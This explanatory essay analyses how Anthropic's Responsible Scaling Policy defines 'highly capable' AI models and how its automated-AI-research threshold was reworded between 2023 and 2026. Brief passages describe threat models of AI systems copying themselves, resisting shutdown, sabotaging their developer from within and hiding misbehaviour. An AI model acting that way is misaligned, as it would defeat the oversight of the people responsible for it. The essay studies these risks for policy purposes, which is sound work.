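# Defining "highly capable" AI models by their ability to automate or accelerate top research teams

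## What does it mean to call an AI model "highly capable"?

"Highly capable" is a label in the safety policy of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic defined it to cover any model that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields relevant to international security. The policy's most demanding precautions are for these models. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company announced that it had met the label's threshold. It based that judgement on its overall pace and its expectations of later models, not on observations of the models it already had.

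### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which precautions a model's abilities call for. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. It covers only catastrophic risks, by which the company means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised the policy often, including four times between April and July 2026, so it matters which version a quotation comes from.

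The framework uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer should take stronger precautions. The first threshold listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. For models past this threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls which trusted users are exempt from them, and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

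Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, drops that general commitment and requires Anthropic to delay its models only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while its rivals continued, the rivals with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. For each threshold, the policy now lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, along with more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to taking alone.

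A model can cross a capability threshold and still be judged to pose a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

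Version 3.0 contains four thresholds, and three of them describe particular routes to catastrophe. One covers known chemical and biological weapons. Another covers models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make new weapons of these kinds, with effects far worse than those of COVID-19. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access and autonomy, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. None covers hacking, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found it odd that Anthropic still left cyber risks out of its core threats. The fourth threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", is the basis for the label "highly capable". It concerns a general ability to do research, which a model can have whether or not anyone intends to make a weapon.

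### The February 2026 definition

Anthropic states the definition twice in version 3.0. It appears in section 1, which sets out the thresholds, and in section 3.6, which covers outside review of Risk Reports, the company's periodic public reports on the dangers its models pose. Under section 3.6, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could "fully automate, or dramatically accelerate" research done by "large, top-tier" teams. The research must be in fields where rapid advances might "threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

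A model fully automates a team's work if it makes the team unnecessary, and accelerates the work if the people remain but get more done. Suppose a team spends 90 of every 100 hours on tasks that a model can do almost instantly, and the other 10 on tasks that only people can do. With the model, the team can finish 100 hours of work in about 10, but the work isn't fully automated because people are still needed to complete it. A model could also replace every member of a team and work no faster than they did. Under the wording of section 3.6, both models could count as highly capable. Section 1 instead says "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate", which suggests that Anthropic sees full automation as one way to dramatically accelerate work.

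Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" covers models that can accelerate top research teams as well as models that can automate them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR had a point under Anthropic's definition, because a model might qualify even if it could not run a research programme unsupervised.

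Anthropic specified how much acceleration counts as dramatic only for AI research, where the model would have to be able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It gave no figure for other work, such as that of a robotics laboratory or a weapons programme, so the text is consistent with a threshold of either two or ten times the normal pace there.

The words "large, top-tier" set a higher standard, but it is unclear how much higher. A model that could do the work of three competent graduate students presumably does not qualify. But "large" could describe a leading university robotics group with perhaps thirty members or a national weapons laboratory with thousands, and "top-tier" could mean the best in the world, the best in one country or simply very good. Size matters because a bigger organization does more kinds of work, and a model would have to master all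 of them to automate the whole organization.

The definition also doesn't specify a cost or a duration. A model that could replace a team at a thousand times the team's payroll would qualify, although hardly anyone would use it that way. A model that doubles a team's speed for one month by clearing a backlog of routine jobs has accelerated the team in some sense, and so has one that doubles its speed for five years. Anthropic seems to have had only the second case in mind, but readers have to infer that.

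Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, is more exact about new chemical and biological weapons. To meet that threshold, a model must let a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that "small number" means something like hundreds, and that "otherwise" means, for instance, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These values are rough, but they give someone who disagrees with a verdict something specific to dispute. For automated research, Anthropic has given comparable details only where the field is AI. There the team is Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers, and a model that replaced them would have to do so at a cost within a factor of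 five of theirs.

The definition also leaves open which fields count. Weapons development affects international security almost by definition. Energy presumably qualifies because it affects the balance of power, since a country that suddenly had far cheaper electricity than its rivals would gain on them in most other things. Anthropic introduces its four fields with "for example", so chip design or space technology might also count. Deciding whether a field counts requires predicting how rapid progress in it would affect relations between states, and testing a model can't provide that prediction. As with the other terms the definition leaves open, Anthropic makes the judgement, and it applies the label if it "concludes" that the model fits.

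### Effective compute, uplift and baseline

The definition's only figure, two years of AI progress in one year, depends on a way to measure progress and an earlier or imagined pace to compare it with. Three terms recur in the argument about this figure.

Effective compute is one measure of progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and the next with 3 × 10²⁶, and has meanwhile learned to get the same result from a third of the operations, effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses these same factors to explain what it would mean to double the rate of progress. At the usual 9× a year, growth compounds to 9 × 9 = 81×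 over two years, so a developer progressing at double the rate would need about 81× in a single year, rather than 18×, which is only twice the usual factor.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools increase the work a person or team gets done in a given time. A programmer who finishes in one day what used to take three has an uplift of 3. The figure depends heavily on which work is counted. If a researcher's typical job takes six hours, half of it spent coding, and the tools triple only the coding speed, the job now takes four hours. The uplift is 3 for the coding but 1.5 for the whole job.

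Uplift describes what researchers get done, not how fast AI improves. The two can differ because doubling the input to research does not always double progress. The February wording could mean either. Anthropic acknowledged this in April and explained that it meant a doubling of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not of researchers' productivity.

A baseline is the past or hypothetical rate of progress that one compares with the current rate. Suppose a score combining many tests of AI models rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research, and now rises by 15. Suppose also that the easy ideas have run out, so the score would now rise by only 7.5 points a year without AI's help. Progress is then 1.5 times as fast as it was in the past and twice as fast as it would be now without AI. In February, Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. By July, it required the rate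 of progress to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. This example would not meet that requirement because progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before.

### From four fields to one

The definition in version 3.0 named four fields, but the test covered only one. Anthropic acknowledged this and said its evaluations would for now "focus specifically on AI R&D", which it thought suited the strengths of current models and was easier to assess than the other fields. It hoped to "develop additional metrics for other domains over time".

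That hope stayed in section 3.6 for little more than five weeks. In version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D described in Section 1" and removed the sentence about metrics for other fields. In the changelog, the company called that version's revisions "mostly clarificatory in nature". It mentioned changing how it puts the threshold into practice, but not removing energy, robotics and weapons from the definition.

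In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which the company's policy page (last updated on 2 December 2026) lists as the latest, section 1 still names all four fields in its description of the threshold, including energy, robotics and weapons development. Directly below, Anthropic says it will consider the threshold met on either of two conditions, both of which concern AI research. The definitions are also slightly circular, because the threshold in section 1 is supposed to reflect the definition of "highly capable" in section 3.6, which defines the term by the threshold in section 1. This does no great harm, since section 1 contains an actual test, but the broad description no longer decides any case.

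The difference would show in a model that was much better at some other science than at AI research. For example, a model that could take over the design work of a leading missile laboratory but gave AI researchers only modest help would have been highly capable under the February wording, although Anthropic had no test that would have revealed it. Under the wording in force since April, it is not highly capable, so it does not trigger the duties that come with the label, such as outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report. How much this matters depends on whether such a model is likely. If any model good enough to transform weapons research would already have transformed AI research, the narrow definition covers every model the broad one did, and covers it sooner. But if a model can transform weapons research without transforming AI research, the narrow definition leaves out the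 kind of model that Anthropic listed the other three fields to cover.

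## Why measure danger by the work of research teams?

Anthropic justifies its definition only by saying that fast progress in the named fields could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power. It doesn't explain how. Researchers at think tanks and at OpenAI, a rival developer, worked on that question in 2025 and 2026, and some steps in their argument are much better supported than others.

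A developer could instead list the dangerous things a model might help people make, as Anthropic does for chemical and biological weapons, but a list covers only what someone has already thought of. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that also let European navies reach countries they could not threaten before.

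They also point out that science has always needed people, which has limited its speed, made it expensive and let rivals see some of what was going on. A government that wanted a new kind of weapon had to recruit scarce specialists, and other governments had some chance of noticing. A model that could do the specialists' work would reduce the need for people in many projects at once, including ones nobody had thought to list.

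### From faster research to a shift in power

If a model can do the work of a leading laboratory's staff, its owner can run many copies of it, and the supply of expert labour no longer depends on how many experts there are. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that a century of technological progress at the recent pace would fit into a decade if total research effort, human and AI combined, grew about 600-fold over that decade, or roughly doubled every year. Human research effort alone grows by less than 5% a year. The estimate allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel.

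In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human total, or about ten million-fold in ten years. That is far more than 600-fold, but the calculation includes thinking as the only input to research. To allow for equipment and slow experiments, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold. They assume the 10,000-fold figure rather than derive it, so the margin of safety in their estimate is less solid than it looks.

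The larger worry is that faster research could upset the balance of power if one country or company gets ahead. A country six months behind another ordinarily lacks six months' worth of technology. If both progress ten times as fast, the same six-month lag leaves it without five years' worth of technology, measured at the ordinary pace. The leader might also make its advantage permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up critical minerals and the best sites for power generation, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas before others recognized their value.

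Governments would have to respond at roughly their present speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that at ten times the pace of history, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Safeguards on the models themselves might lag too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

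### Energy, robots, weapons and AI itself

The case for energy is largely economic. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever put fusion power on the grid or developed a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world". Denser batteries would also have a direct military use, because they would keep unmanned craft in the field for longer. Energy use also has plenty of room to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would increase it a hundredfold.

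Human labour limits how fast industry can expand, and robots that could build factories and more robots would remove that limit. *The industrial explosion* outlines how this might happen. People would first do physical work under AI direction, which the essay estimates could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories would follow, and could copy themselves about once a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from data on American industry, estimating that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. After ten years, a country would produce about a thousand times as much as when it started. It could build weapons on the same scale, so it might overwhelm a rival without inventing anything new.

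In a weapons example, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles and stay hidden. Before the last of them was first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. Russia and three NATO countries rely on such submarines to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A navy that could suddenly find them would weaken that deterrent without building any new bombs.

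Better AI could itself be a military advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre of the research organization RAND asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top-1% programmers at the touch of a button. Mitre warned that a sufficiently capable system might find and exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy couldn't retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

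### Why AI research comes first

Anthropic starts with AI because it is easier to test, and also because faster AI research could improve models so quickly that all the other threats, including those from energy, robotics and weapons, would soon follow. A model that speeds up AI research gives its owner a better model, which might then speed up research on batteries, robots and missiles.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed about how likely runaway progress was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for now. The report describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", because the acceleration could happen secretly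 inside a company and have few visible effects until the company's systems began operating outside it.

The weak point in the argument is the inference from skill at AI research to skill in other fields. Some participants thought it obvious that a model able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly data and long trial and error in each new field. Pruet and colleagues offer some support for the first view by noting that models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. But a model can do all of those tasks on a computer, so the pattern is weaker evidence about whether it could run a fusion laboratory.

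Even if the skills carry over, physical industry would probably change later. According to *The industrial explosion*, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. This is a reason to watch AI research first, since it should give the earliest warning. It also means that a company could cross the threshold well before the balance of power changed.

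### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed forecasters about two steps of this argument. The participants were eight experts on forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events but no special expertise in AI.

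METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration, while Anthropic's February 2026 threshold required a twofold one. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The participants then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was almost unchanged at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups would have learned little from success at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained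 much more sceptical.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

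The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. The pattern of disagreement is probably more informative than the percentages. Better evidence about what AI could do in research brought the groups closer on how fast AI would progress, but they would have remained far apart on the consequences even if they had agreed on the speed. So knowing that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold isn't enough to determine whether it would disrupt the balance of power.

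### Would a lead in research become a lead in power?

The superforecasters' doubts resemble the common objection that discoveries take years to build and deploy. Mitre told the Senate that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

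MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. They also expect AI to design far better experiments and robots eventually to carry them out. The point about averages supports their claim about technology as a whole, but it supports Anthropic's definition less well. Work on energy, robotics and many weapons requires people to build and test physical things, and rapid progress in mathematics wouldn't remove that need. The objection is weakest for cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

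Toner and colleagues suggest that deployment lag, the delay between automation inside AI companies and its effects elsewhere, might also give governments time to respond with policy. But a rival government might act before it knows how long the delay will be. In the simple two-country model that Pruet and colleagues describe, the country that is behind has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually. If it expects, rightly or wrongly, that they will arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, a pre-emptive attack starts to look better than waiting.

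Two RAND publications suggest that such expectations already influence strategy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming, lasting advantage is a serious danger to the United States. It favours making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If that argument is right, a company might make rivals more nervous by announcing that it has crossed a threshold defined by the balance of power.

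Another objection is that no lead would last, because rivals would copy the leader's models. Only a few countries produce the most capable models, but many groups aren't far behind, as Pruet and colleagues acknowledge. Copying would make it harder for one state to dominate, but it would also put dangerous abilities in more hands. If the computing needed were cheap enough, small groups might be able to develop destabilizing weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers both the possibility that AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance and the possibility that it would mainly spread the means of destruction. The case for Anthropic's threshold doesn't depend on which is right, but the choice of precautions does. Guarding a model against theft helps in either case, whereas an agreement between two leading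 powers does little about a weapon that dozens of groups can make.

### Faster research also protects

Faster research could also bring cures, cheap power and better defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large benefits and don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the ordinary pace. They suggest protecting against engineered diseases with ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens.

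Whether these defences would help depends on which capabilities arrive first. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI makes attacks easier to predict before it makes them easier to carry out, faster AI research would be a net benefit, because defences would be stronger at each level of danger. The reverse order would be harmful, and it seems more likely for some technologies. A swarm of small drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and given to people before it protects anyone, while an attacker can release a pathogen without any of those steps.

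The same ability often serves both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair them or to exploit them. Anthropic's definition doesn't distinguish between protective and destructive research, so a model that dramatically accelerated only defensive work could in principle have counted as highly capable under the February wording. That would be a serious flaw if the definition were used to ban models, but it matters less in a threshold for precautions, because a model good enough to transform defensive research would probably be worth stealing for other purposes.

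### A threshold this high may come too late

By the time a model can replace a top research team, weaker models may already have done some of the damage. Anthropic's separate, earlier thresholds for chemical and biological weapons reduce this problem for those weapons, but there are no such thresholds for energy, robotics or other kinds of weapons.

It also takes time to establish what a model can do. When Anthropic's models began passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company supported a long laboratory trial to learn how dangerous they were. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Evidence about AI research may also come late. Toner and colleagues expect little evidence on whether models can do the hardest parts of the work, such as choosing a research direction, until shortly before full automation.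 Companies also often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so outsiders may learn of an acceleration only after it has begun.

Some precautions also take years to prepare. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it cited a RAND report's judgement that no one could yet protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. A developer that began work on such protection only after crossing the threshold would start far too late.

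The policy partly addresses this. Since July 2026, its threshold has covered a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models is also some evidence that the threshold didn't come too late for the first models it may have covered, but that estimate could quickly go out of date if progress has doubled.

Lower thresholds would give more warning but would also cover more models that turn out to be harmless. Anthropic has said since February that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions. Version 3.4 of the policy repeats the suggestion but adds no such threshold for automated research.

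## How has the test for AI research been worded, and why did it keep changing?

Anthropic's policy at first had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The 2026 versions differ enough that the same year of progress can pass the test in one version and fail it in the next.

### From self-copying models to AI research

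When Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its policy, its main worry about autonomous AI was that models could copy themselves, gather money and computing power, and stop people from shutting them down. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own reached level 3, which required much stronger security.

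Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test for those signs, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. Another was to add a feature to widely used web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. AI research came up only in an early guess that level 4 might include models whose theft would massively boost a malicious AI programme.

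Anyone with the model and the task list could have run this test and counted the passes, which isn't true of any later version. But a fixed list soon goes out of date. Anthropic replaced the sample tasks with ones it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the change among a few cases where it had not followed the policy exactly.

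In version 2.0, from the same month, Anthropic demoted replication to a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not have to apply them yet. The company said it had used replication as a trigger while it came to understand the threats better, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had listed called for level 3 protections.

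The same version introduced the threshold for AI research, for two reasons. A model that greatly sped up AI development might produce new dangers faster than Anthropic could evaluate them. It might also be an early sign that models would soon automate research in other fields.

### A junior researcher or a thousandfold year

A model would cross the October 2024 threshold if it could do the whole job of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic would judge the first from representative tasks. It could rule out both by showing that the model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, the same length as the replication tasks of 2023.

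An appendix put a number on "dramatically". The acceleration would count if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35× a year, which it got by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2× from more training compute
- 2.8× from better algorithms
- 3× from improvements made after the main training run

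Two such years give 35 × 35 = 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×.

The figure is uncertain because Anthropic called the last factor an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. If the true factor were 2 rather than 3, growth would be about 24× a year and 550× over two years, so the threshold would be less than half as high.

This measure also didn't depend on why effective compute had grown. A company that bought enough chips to reach 1,000× in a year would have met the condition as written, even if no model had contributed to the research.

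### Two levels in March 2025

In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. The 35× estimate and the thousandfold increase in one year stayed in the appendix, where they now defined AI R&D-5.

The stated purpose of the split was to clarify which abilities called for more than level 3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic had expected that a model meeting either half of the test would need protection against theft by governments, especially if it caused dramatic acceleration. Under version 2.2, after the split, Anthropic required that protection only for AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, it required level 3 security, which is meant to stop thieves without government backing, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

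The split lowered the expected security for a model that could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic gave a reason in May 2025, when it revised a footnote about insiders. It argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which better protection against theft would do little to prevent.

AI R&D-4 became hard to apply within a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out required more subjective judgements than the company liked. This was a problem because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic therefore chose to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude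 Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed AI R&D-4.

### February 2026: one level again

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. Anthropic kept the idea of fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year but removed the entry-level researcher and the 35× estimate. The test no longer named effective compute as the thing to measure and referred only to "AI progress", with no unit.

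Anthropic's general reason was that AI was changing too fast for the company to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems were safe. Anthropic moved the concern about sabotage, previously the main point of AI R&D-4, to a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily.

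The burden of proof also changed. Doubtful cases used to count as crossing the threshold, but under version 3.0 a model crosses it only when Anthropic determines that the model could compress the two years into one.

### April 2026: progress, not productivity

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) specified that AI progress had to double, rather than researchers' productivity, which the February wording had left unclear. It also made three other changes. It added a second way to cross the threshold, through models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. It required that the automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain much of the doubling, so a doubling that came simply from buying more chips would not count. And it replaced the historical baseline, the rate of progress in 2018–2024, with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were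 contributing little to AI research.

In its public note on the update, Anthropic mentioned the clarification about productivity but not the new baseline. The next two updates, later in April and in May, did not change the test.

### The July 2026 test in full

Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, contains the current test. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it determines that either of these is true:

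- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

The substitution route doesn't require any acceleration. If the research staff cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work at the same pace would qualify at $4 billion but not at $6 billion. The test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic doesn't have to dismiss anyone for them to qualify. But they must be able to replace the entire research staff, so a model that could do the work of all but the twenty best researchers would fall short.

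Under the acceleration route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI's overall capabilities at double each of two baseline rates. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. The other, added in July, is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. In April, it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

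The baselines can be written as a formula. Let *r* be the present rate of progress, *c* the rate Anthropic would expect now without AI's help, and *h* the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. The April test required

*r* ≥ 2*c*,

and the July test requires

*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*),

or twice whichever baseline is higher. The two tests give different answers only when *c* is lower than *h*, which means that progress without AI would now be slower than it was at its best.

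The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before its measurements show any doubling, as it did in November. The October 2024 yardstick already included projected as well as observed growth.

### A steady year that AI kept from slowing

The July change came from asking whether a model has crossed the threshold if AI progress holds steady, or even slows, but Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without advanced AI tools.

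In a hypothetical example, a capability index (a single score that merges many benchmarks) rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, never sustaining a faster pace, and rises by 10 points again this year. Because chips have become scarce and the easy ideas have run out, it would have risen by only 5 points this year without AI's help. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but a graph of the index is still a straight line.

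| Wording | Rise needed this year | Actual rise | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 20 points (twice the 2018–2024 rate of 10) | 10 points | No |
| April 2026 | 10 points (twice the 5 expected without AI) | 10 points | Yes |
| July 2026 | 20 points (twice the higher of 5 and 10) | 10 points | No |

The February answer depends on reading the wording literally. Anthropic asked then what a model *could* do, and someone might argue that a model able to double progress in a bad year could also have doubled it under 2018–2024 conditions. On that reading, the February answer is also yes, and the April baseline only spelled out what Anthropic had meant.

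The changelog of version 3.4 gives Anthropic's reason for answering no. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong case for expecting the steady trend to continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces still better AI at a growing pace, and a steady trend shows no sign of that.

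This is convincing if the slowdown is permanent, as it might be if the good ideas have run out, but less so if the slowdown could end. Suppose that next year new chip factories open and progress without AI returns to 10 points. If AI still doubles the rate, the index will rise by 20, which crosses the threshold even though the models' research ability hasn't changed that year. The test covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, so Anthropic could avoid being taken by surprise, but only if it foresaw the recovery.

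If progress without AI instead fell to 1 point a year and AI kept the total at 10, AI would account for nine-tenths of all progress, but the acceleration route still would not apply. The substitution route would still cover this case once the models could do all of the staff's work, regardless of how the index changed.

### Historical or counterfactual?

A historical baseline is easier to check, because anyone who accepts the index can look up how fast it rose between 2018 and 2024. But a comparison with the past also includes the effects of everything else that has changed. If progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, mostly because of a spending boom, and would have been 18 without AI, it would have doubled against the historical baseline even though AI added only a ninth. The April and July tests both rule this case out, because they require twice the rate without AI, which would be 36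 points a year.

A counterfactual baseline isolates AI's contribution, which Anthropic wants to know, but nobody can observe that baseline. The company has to estimate how fast its research would go if its staff lost most of AI's help, and that gets harder as fewer of them remember working that way. Anthropic also doesn't specify what else to hold fixed. Without AI tools, it might have hired more people or run different experiments, so the estimate depends on which of these changes it includes.

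By requiring both comparisons, Anthropic rules out the spending boom and the steady year, but it makes the test stricter than the steady year required. Requiring progress to be faster than before would have been enough to rule out that case. The new baseline is instead the *fastest* sustained rate, not the usual one. Suppose the index usually rose by 10 points a year but once rose by 13 a year over three generations of models. If AI now lifts the rate from 10 to 22, progress has more than doubled by the standards of both February and April, but it fails the July test, which requires 26. One defence of the stricter test, though not the reason Anthropic gave, is that rates of progress vary by chance, so twice an ordinary rate might be only a little above a good spell.

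The historical half of the July test requires someone to decide when AI's contributions to AI research became significant, because the policy gives no date. If Anthropic counted a fast recent stretch of 15 points a year as progress made without much help from AI, the index would have to rise by 30 points a year to cross the threshold. If it decided that AI was already contributing significantly by then, 26 points a year would be enough.

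### Clarification or a moved line?

Anthropic introduced the April edits as minor and said they did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged that the edits to this test involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. It was more open about the July change. In the changelog, it described the threshold as revised and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to turn into something the company can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change under the heading "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D".

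Choosing progress over productivity was a fair clarification, since the February wording referred to progress and not to researchers' output. The new baseline changed the test itself, making it easier to pass in some years and harder in others, and readers would not have learned of this from the April note. The July change could only make the acceleration route harder to satisfy than it had been in April.

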